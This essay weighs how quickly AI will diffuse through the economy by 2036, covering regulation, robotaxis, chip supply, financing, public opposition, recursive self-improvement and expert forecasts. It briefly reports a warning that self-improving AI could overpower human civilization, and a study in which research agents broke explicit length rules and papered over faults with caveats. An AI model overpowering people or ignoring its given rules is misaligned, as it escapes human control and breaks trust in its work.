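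Few doctors used the AI system for checking the eyes of people with diabetes. It got its own national billing code only in 2021. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched a large database of American insurance claims and found only about 15,000 for AI eye tests of this kind up to mid-2023. The database doesn't cover every patient, but more than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors recommend that most of them get an eye check every year or two. Even if the system had been more accurate, it would not have got a billing code any sooner, and each clinic would still have had to buy a special camera.

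Approval is even harder to apply to the AI of 2026. The regulator approves a particular device for a particular use, but people can ask a general-purpose model anything, and its developer may replace it within months. The regulator has begun to adapt its rules. In late 2024, for example, it issued final guidance on how makers of AI devices can get planned updates approved in advance.

American law also regulates AI assistants less strictly than agents. Software that supports a doctor's decision can be exempt from medical device rules if the doctor can review the reasons for its advice, but software that decides alone usually can't be. A hospital can therefore adopt an assistant much sooner than an agent, even if both use the same model. But the doctor who uses the assistant remains liable, so she has to check its work, which limits the time it saves.

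### Driverless cars and robots

Google began work on driverless cars in 2009 and later spun the project off as Waymo. It intended the cars to use freeways from the start, but the public could not take a driverless Waymo on one until November 2025, according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A year later Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, most of them on city streets.

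Waymo's growth has slowed more than the headlines suggest. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and that they would probably reach a million by early 2026. Rides had been doubling every five months, but over the next 19 months they only about doubled.

Unlike a software company, Waymo has to buy, charge and clean a car for every 18 or so daily rides it adds. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts its fleet at just over 4,000 cars in 15 cities. These cars drove 50 million miles without a driver in the second quarter of 2026, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. At that rate, Waymo covers about one in every 15,000 miles driven in America. If its mileage keeps doubling every 19 months, its share will be about 0.5% in 2036, or about 7% if it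 doubles every year. Rivals may add to this, but most Americans would still be driving themselves.

The cars' safety record is good. Waymo calculates that over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have. Researchers at an insurer-funded institute independently found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Clubic points out that Waymo's own figures cover only city streets and depend on an estimate of how many minor crashes people fail to report. It adds that in the institute's study, Waymo's cars did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin.

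California's ban covered freeways, which Waymo's figures leave out. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, and that another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic the next day. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, recalled its fleet in June to fix the fault and returned to freeways in July. The state imposed the ban on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. A low crash rate on city streets doesn't show that the cars are safe around road crews on freeways, and the state had reason to act on a fault that had come back after a repair.

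The ban will end when Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, so better AI would loosen this limit directly. The need for regulatory approval to expand was a different kind of limit. On 28 January, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) to let it serve more of the state and use a new vehicle, and the commission approved the request on 14 August. Until then, Waymo had to give Californians free rides in the new cars (Ars Technica, *Free Waymo rides in California?*, 2026). But this delay took up only about half a year of Waymo's seventeen. Most of that time seems to have gone into making the cars drive well enough, so Waymo is better evidence for the premise about dependability than for the one about outside limits.

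California has also made its rules more flexible. In 2023 it suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later gave up on robotaxis. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) explains that rules from April 2026 let the state restrict part of a service, which is why Waymo could keep serving city streets.

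General-purpose robots are much further behind. Factories install more than half a million industrial robots a year, but most of these repeat a fixed set of movements. Manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, and many of those went to laboratories and demonstrations. When the company 1X began taking orders that year for a $20,000 household robot called Neo, it planned to have an employee steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. General-purpose robots are held back more by their AI than by laws, so better models could help a great deal. But even a perfect model would need a body with good hands, and companies have to build each body rather than copy it like software.

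### How many agents the chips can run

Office agents need chips, even though they don't need bodies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's newest chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a capable open model. These chips supplied about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, so dividing total output by 35 gives the number of agents that could work at once. That number falls steeply as each agent has to keep more text in memory. The last column applies Epoch AI's estimate that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year.

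| Text that each agent keeps in view | Total output per second, end of 2025 | Agents at once, end of 2025 | Agents at once, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens (ordinary use) | 20 billion tokens | 570 million | 1.9 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (an average coding request) | 6 billion | 170 million | 580 million |
| 128,000 tokens (a long coding session) | 500 million | 14 million | 49 million |

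Growth may have been faster than this. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses a measure designed for agents' work and counts all the AI chips sold up to mid-2026. However, the measure describes the hardware's theoretical capacity. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, one of the newest chips produced only about half the predicted output (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026).

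An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, the same as 4.2 full-time workers. Even the 49 million agents in the bottom row could therefore work as many hours as about 200 million full-time workers, twice the number of knowledge workers in the United States. But the same chips also have to train new models and answer chat questions. If a fifth of the chips ran agents, the agents could work as many hours as about 40 million full-time workers, or fewer with the largest models, which need more computing for each token.

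In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. But if agents become dependable, a lack of chips won't keep them out of most offices until 2036. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the hardware from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models.

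A shortage would raise prices long before the chips ran out. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, so demand relative to supply would triple every year if prices stayed the same. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, or $75,000 over 250 working days, which few firms would pay to help a bookkeeper.

However, costs are falling quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the low end, work that costs $75,000 now would cost about $8,300 after one year and $900 after two. Scarce chips would therefore mostly restrict the newest models to the firms that can pay most, while everyone else would use the best models from a year or two earlier.

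Electricity may become a tighter limit than chips. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity consumption will roughly double between 2025 and 2030. If the capacity to run models grew 3.4-fold a year over those five years, it would become about 450 times as large. AI uses only part of data centres' electricity, so its consumption could much more than double, and newer chips do more with each unit of power. Together, these two effects still seem unlikely to make up the difference. Either data centres will use far more electricity than the agency expects, or capacity will grow much more slowly towards 2030.

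### Whether AI revenue can pay for the data centres

Wang and Chen also cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will invest about $765 billion in AI in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. Revenue is much smaller. Li and Bye calculate that if the leading model developers' revenues keep growing fivefold each year, they will reach a rate of about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, which implies roughly $200 billion a year at the end of 2026.

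Comparing the two figures directly is a little unfair, because a data centre earns money for several years. If the equipment lasts five years, writing off the 2026 investment costs about $150 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. Present revenue could just about cover that annual cost for one year's investment, but not for five such years in a row. Some of these data centres also support search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, whose revenue isn't included in the figure. Even so, investors are clearly paying for growth that hasn't happened yet.

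Li and Bye's projection of computing power may depend on demand growing even faster than it has for AI companies so far. If only 20% of that computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year, several times what the present trend would deliver. If demand doesn't grow that fast, prices will have to fall or chips will stand idle.

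A crash would stop some of the building, but it might not slow the spread of AI much. People kept taking up the internet after the dot-com crash, partly over cables that bankrupt companies had laid. Chips would be less useful in the long run, because they go out of date within several years, while a cable can last for decades. But the owners of idle chips would still have good reason to rent them out cheaply, and firms that now find agents too expensive could try them. Financing is therefore a serious limit on how good AI gets, since each new generation of models needs more money, but a weaker limit on how widely people use existing models. Wang and Chen see bubbles only in parts of the industry, such as speculative data centres and start-ups with thin profits.

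### Public opposition, courts and governments

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development. But worried people use AI too, and about half of adults use chatbots. Concern matters more when people can act on it together, for example at a planning meeting.

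Public opposition to AI can focus on nearby data centres, where residents worry about electricity bills, noise and water use. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion in American projects that opposition had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the next three months. Of the first $64 billion, $46 billion was delayed rather than blocked, and developers can often find a way round a refusal. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer then changed the design to use much less water and continued with the project outside the city limits. Better AI won't reduce this opposition and may well increase it, since more useful AI needs more data centres and threatens more jobs.

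Some opponents have gone to court. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes a suit that Public Citizen and other non-profits brought on 12 November against OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. A court seems unlikely to halt a whole industry on this basis, but a long case could force the companies to disclose documents they would prefer to keep private. Financial Express reports that a suit from September makes the opposite complaint, accusing the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money.

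The European Union has stronger tools. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Anthropic took in roughly $16 billion in the first half of 2026, so its largest possible fine would be around $1 billion. It spent nearly ten times that on computing in the third quarter. A company of this size could absorb the fine as a business expense, but it could not ignore the loss of the European market. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

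President Trump has dismissed fears of rogue AI as a hoax and doesn't want to slow AI development for fear that China will get ahead, according to Financial Express. American firms may therefore get access to some models before European firms do, and European companies would then press their governments to relax the rules.

Some people who run AI companies are now also calling for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for one in an essay called "We must pace the frontier". Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company could pace its development together with other laboratories, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, wants voluntary slowdowns until companies share a safety standard. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, calls predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense". Some venture capitalists suspect the leading companies of protecting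 their lead, and Beijing suspects the United States of the same. These critics all have interests of their own, but a pause would indeed help whoever was ahead when it began, unless it also covered the models that companies use only internally.

At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks agents can complete would double between six and seven times in two years. A two-year pause would therefore leave agents able to complete tasks only about a hundredth as long as they otherwise could. If limited ability is what keeps agents out of most work, such a pause would greatly change the role of AI in 2036. But like restrictions on a single new model, it would leave existing models on sale. If old databases, approvals and habits are the main obstacle, companies could spend the two years putting those models to use, and 2036 might look much the same as it would have without the pause.

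## The argument that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies

Most people who expect AI to spread quickly accept that old databases, approvals and habits slow companies down. They think AI will get past these obstacles in years rather than decades, for four reasons:

- AI reaches people through devices they already own.
- An AI agent can learn a workplace as a new employee does, so nobody has to rebuild the workplace around it.
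- Competition punishes firms that wait.
- AI that does AI research will shorten every later step, because the remaining obstacles will face far more capable systems.

### Adoption without permission

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is the best-known reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that hospitals and courts still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to predict blood poisoning or reoffending. Alexander's group replies that a hospital needs meetings, a contract and staff training to introduce a prediction tool, while a doctor can open ChatGPT between patients. They cite one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. They conclude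 that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious ones.

Their figures count anyone who uses AI at all. Bick and colleagues found that only about 4% of American workers who evaluate patients' conditions use AI for that task, although many of those workers are nurses. More importantly, people can start using a chatbot without telling their employer, but they can't do that with an agent that orders blood tests in the hospital's name. This premise therefore supports the rapid spread of chatbots much better than that of agents.

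### Hiring an agent instead of installing one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the new-employee argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared the chatbots of the time to a clever new hire five minutes into the job, who hasn't read the company's documents or met any colleagues. He expected developers to fix this by about 2027 and produce a "drop-in remote worker" that could join a firm, read its messages, use its software and work alone for weeks. Firms already know how to take on staff, so they wouldn't need to redesign anything.

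Aschenbrenner added that weaker models take a lot of work to fit into a business, and that many firms might not finish that work before the drop-in workers arrived. The economic effects would then come suddenly. If he is right, the shallow use of AI in 2026 is a poor basis for predicting its use in 2030.

The agents of 2026 can read messages and operate office software, but they still don't learn from six months in a job as a person does. An agent can also be easy to hire but hard to trust. A firm can let a new accountant make payments partly because she would lose her career if she stole the money. It needs another safeguard for an agent, and most firms haven't worked out what that should be.

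### Competition

If bold firms gain enough from AI, cautious ones have to follow them or lose customers. AI companies' revenue suggests that some firms do gain a lot. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. Growth sped up even though sales usually grow more slowly as a business gets bigger.

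Part of this acceleration comes from a change in the mix of companies. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up as Anthropic's share rose even if neither company grew faster than before. Much of the revenue also comes from a small number of very heavy users, many of them software companies. Competition is strong among software companies because a customer can switch to a better program within weeks, but it is much weaker for the only hospital in a town.

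### How AI research could feed on itself

The argument for very fast change depends mainly on recursive self-improvement. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model then does even more of the work, so the one after it also arrives sooner.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors, follows this loop month by month at a fictional company. In January 2027 the company's agents triple the pace at which it improves its algorithms. By March it runs 200,000 copies of an agent that programs better than any person, but the pace rises only to four times the original, because experiments still need computing time and better programming brings diminishing returns. Later in the year the agents also become better than people at choosing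 and interpreting experiments, and the company then makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

A detailed story can seem more probable than it is, since every added detail could turn out differently. But *AI 2027* also argues that the loop speeds up once AI takes over research judgment as well as programming, and that the results then make present estimates of what AI can't do irrelevant. Alexander and his colleagues expect a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, to help with obstacles outside the laboratory too, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

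The loop speeds up only if each model's boost to research outweighs the added difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose the first new generation of models takes 12 months to develop, and each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did.

| Difficulty of each generation, compared with the one before | Time to develop the fifth | Time to develop all five |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.4 months | 2.6 years |
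| 1.5 times as hard | 12 months | 5 years |
| Twice as hard | 38 months | 9.6 years |

In the bottom row, AI helps with research just as much as in the top row, but progress still slows. Good evidence that AI speeds up research is therefore not enough to show that an explosion is coming. Alexander and his colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation will increase gradually rather than suddenly, but point out that a gradual curve can still become extremely steep. In 2025 they expected the loop to begin within two to ten years.

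### Perfect remote workers at a dollar an hour

A thought experiment can separate how good AI is from how fast it spreads. Suppose remote workers become available tomorrow, in any number, for a dollar an hour. They can do anything a very capable person can do through a computer, and they are as dependable as the best human staff.

A software firm with 100 employees sells a scheduling program to dentists. For about $880,000 a year, it can hire 100 remote workers who work around the clock, matching the hours of 420 full-time staff. Within a month they have fixed every known bug and built every feature customers asked for, and the managers struggle to think of anything else dentists want. By the second year, rival firms have the same workers, prices have collapsed, and the larger dental chains have their own remote workers write the software. The firm has changed completely and needs few of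 its original employees, but its owners may be no richer.

A hospital changes more slowly. It spends much of the first year deciding which patient records the remote workers may see and who is responsible for their mistakes. After that, they take over billing, scheduling and letters. If nurses used to spend a third of each shift on records, they now have 50% more time for patients. But insurers have hired remote workers too, and use them to dispute the hospital's bills. A licensed doctor still has to sign prescriptions. Someone who needs a new hip still waits for an operating theatre, and training a theatre nurse takes more than a month. After two years the paperwork has nearly gone and waiting lists are shorter, but the hospital has about as many beds and clinical staff as before.

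A building company used to need 14 months for a house: two for the drawings, four for the permit and eight for construction. Remote workers now finish the drawings overnight, and better scheduling saves a month on site. If the town also uses remote workers to check plans, the permit might take a week and the house just over seven months. Otherwise, every builder's faster applications join the same queue, and the house takes 11 months or more. The price falls much less. If drawings and office work were 10% of the cost, getting them for free would make the house only about 10% cheaper. The company might gain more by having a remote expert guide a novice electrician through a phone camera, but the novice would still need practice and, in many places, a licence.

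Even perfect agents would transform some businesses within two years and leave others recognisable. For office work, this is much faster than "decades". Hospitals and building sites would change much less, unless the agents also invented better robots, which somebody would then have to build.

The experiment also ignores the mistakes that real agents make and the limited supply of chips to run them. It is best read as a rough upper limit on how quickly agents could spread through ordinary businesses if they stopped improving once they were as good as very capable people.

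### Effects that need only a few users

The world could also change a great deal before most businesses adopt AI. Alexander and his colleagues think the most important adopters are the AI laboratories, the government and the military. They point to the tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025. When people asked four popular AI models how to set tariffs, all four recommended a formula much like the one the government had used. The government denied using AI, but if an official did use it, one conversation affected world trade while adding only minutes to the time the country spent using AI.

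AI laboratories have expert staff, first access to new models and few regulators, so most of the usual reasons for slow adoption don't apply to them. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of it AI, and almost entirely out of public view. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the systems produced by recursive self-improvement could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine adds that few of even the people most worried about AI fear a catastrophe within months.

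Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from its use outside the laboratory. This is convincing for prosperity, because doubling output per person would require building more houses and treating more patients, which a few laboratories can't do alone. It is much less convincing for weapons, hacking or scientific discovery, where a single organisation can have worldwide effects. A transformation of that kind would also leave very few people in control of AI, at least at first, regardless of who received the money.

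### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the clearest cases of AI changing a profession quickly. Rodriguez recounts that by late 2026 AI had helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding the set of links with the smallest total length that connects a whole network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such a method for decades.

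The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts this in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* and says that using AI this way has become standard. In another post that month, he described an AI-assisted result by Yupan Liu on quantum proofs that would have been one of the best of 2025, but that he had almost forgotten within days.

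These fields have few of the obstacles found in a hospital. A mathematician can try an AI model without permission, a failed attempt harms no one, and other people can check a proof. Researchers also compete to be first, so those who wait to use AI risk losing to those who don't.

Submissions to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, roughly doubled from one edition to the next. The previous two editions each received about 800, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. If each paper needs three reports, referees have to write about 5,000 reports instead of 2,400. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The organisers now allow each author at most five submissions, publish the submissions with the authors' names, and require a video in which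 an author explains the work. Authors and referees may both use AI.

Other institutions also reacted quickly. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theorists urged hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test how well candidates understand them. On 1 October arXiv, where researchers in many fields post papers before publication, limited each person to two submissions a month, which its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) calls a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years to 40,363, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that they rose again in October, to 42,152. Most researchers probably never submitted more than two papers a month.

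Those who expect AI to spread quickly can fairly count all this as diffusion and not just adoption, because it includes changes in how people work, publish and judge one another. It has taken about a year or two. Institutions can evidently change their rules within months when they have to, which is a reason to be less confident that organisational change takes decades.

But those who expect slow diffusion can point out that the bottleneck moved from finding proofs to reading and understanding them, and that people responded by limiting the flow of proofs. The effects outside the profession are also small so far. Programmers already had ways to connect networks that were almost as fast in practice, so the new method will save them little. AI's progress also varies across mathematical questions. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, describes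 AI-assisted searches that raised a record for elliptic curves, a family of equations, from 29 to 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody yet knows whether the record can rise forever.

### Two research papers and six days

AI research is harder to automate than a proof when the research question has no obvious test for a correct answer. In August, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how well AI agents handle such questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and gave it to an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote as they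 would a conference paper.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed. They scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, although one scored 3 out of 4 for originality. The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, then gave up on them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also broke explicit rules on paper length and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

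The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. These reviews never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes other studies in which agents failed to revise their ideas after an experiment.

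Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their well-known position on self-improvement could have influenced the work, and say they recruited collaborators who don't all share it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions, so the result wasn't limited to one system. But developers have released stronger models since. The study also tested agents working alone, while laboratories mostly use them alongside researchers. An agent that needs a researcher to tell it each day that it is on the wrong track would fail this test but could still save that researcher weeks of work.

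### The newest evidence from inside the laboratories

METR looked for such savings at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. Scores on a combined index of tests have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the speedup.

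METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers.

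Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others develop AI faster, which would make the risks worse. That motive is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment about the most important number in the debate.

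The speed-up is close to what *AI 2027* projected, though thezvi puts it several months ahead of that schedule in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The scenario assumes that about half of AI progress normally comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. If total progress doubles while computing power grows as before, algorithmic progress must triple, which the scenario doesn't project until January 2027. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.6.

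In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. If they are accurate, the company's overall pace could still have only doubled, since that is the effect of a 12-fold speedup on just over half of the work. Even if AI did that share instantly, the pace would rise only to about 2.2 times the original. A much larger acceleration would require AI to take over the rest, which probably includes the judgment that the agents lacked in August.

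There are early signs of this at OpenAI. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). By November's GPT-6.2 Astra, the coding agent was contributing too. One researcher said his main idea worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Staff who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

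OpenAI says it has already reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028. Staff still rarely gave agents high-level planning to do. The agents are also expensive. OpenAI reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days.

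*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, calls the acceleration of AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in ability. It suggests that planners should reconsider slow scenarios if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Agents can already complete such projects when they are easy to specify. It is much less clear whether agents are close to automating more than half of AI research, since speeding up work isn't the same as doing it without people.

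### Limits that faster research would leave in place

Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if agents acquired good judgment, automated research would run into further bottlenecks, such as computing power and the need to collect real-world data. Others may not be apparent until progress reaches them. Few people worried about powering data centres, for example, until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion.

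The two sides disagree most sharply over how much AI has to learn from the world. Google's AlphaZero became better at chess than any person within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars took well over a decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to the consequences of mistakes on real roads. Alexander and his colleagues reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay came from AI learning inefficiently from examples, which better AI could fix.

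They are probably right about driving, and the same reply applies to much office work, where a more efficient learner would need fewer corrections. It doesn't apply when the process being studied is slow. A brilliant AI could choose a better heart drug and design a smaller trial, but to find out whether the drug prevents heart attacks over five years, patients would still have to take it for five years. A faster answer would require regulators to accept a prediction in place of the trial, and they would need a record of accurate predictions first.

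If laboratories kept working at twice the old pace without speeding up further, the models of 2036 would be about as good as those that would otherwise have arrived in 2046. This would greatly help the software firm in the thought experiment, which can start using a new model the week it is released. But the hospital would still have only ten years to train nurses, build operating theatres and test drugs.

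## What experts, economists and forecasting groups expect

Many economists' forecasts imply that the whole economy will change as slowly as hospitals do, while some of the people who watch AI laboratories most closely expect upheaval within a year or two. The main surveys cover 2030, 2040 and 2050, so a forecast for 2036 has to be inferred from their results.

### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed a standing panel about AI roughly once a month since June 2025. The panel consists of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds, which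 drew on 339 experts.

Experts and members of the public forecast what share of American working hours would be "assisted by generative AI" in 2030, as measured by a later edition of the survey by Bick and colleagues or a similar one. The median expert predicted 18% and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The median member of the public predicted 10%.

The panel saw a starting figure of 2%, but a later version of the survey put it at about 4%. Their forecast of 18% by the end of 2030 therefore implied little more than a fourfold rise, not the ninefold rise they thought they were predicting, and they might have gone higher had they known. The share reached 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 and would have to grow by about 26% a year to meet the forecast. If every worker used AI as much as today's users do, the share would be 16%, and reaching 18% would then require only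 slightly heavier use.

The 18% figure doesn't distinguish the chatbot forecast from the agent forecast, though, because it counts hours of assisted work. A bookkeeper who consults a chatbot all day adds eight hours, while an agent that closes the books by itself may add none.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports the panel's answers to broader questions, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. One question used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8 (a technology of the century), the Industrial Revolution at level 9 (a technology of the millennium) and events like the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as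 the Industrial Revolution, up from 32% in the summer of 2025. These answers can't be scored, because the institute considers the question too subjective to settle.

Another question concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do.
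- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. That makes the overall chance by 2039 roughly 20% (80% × 25%). Superforecasters' median date was 2047.

### A share of votes is not a probability

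The panel's best-known result concerns three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, regardless of how widely it is adopted. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take a person up to five days, and a company could replace nearly all its customer service staff. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best human minds, and robots can make a hot drink, do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home.

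The survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, and the institute first reported these figures as the chance of each scenario happening. But an expert who was certain that 23 out of 100 panellists would choose "rapid", and so sure that it would lose the vote, would answer 23%. So would an expert who saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that all 100 would choose it, and otherwise expected nobody to. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its wording in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

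Critics also objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. A co-author of the survey replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. At the end of 2026, picking the closest match may already be difficult. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which is no longer true in mathematics, but general-purpose household robots still can't do what the scenario describes.

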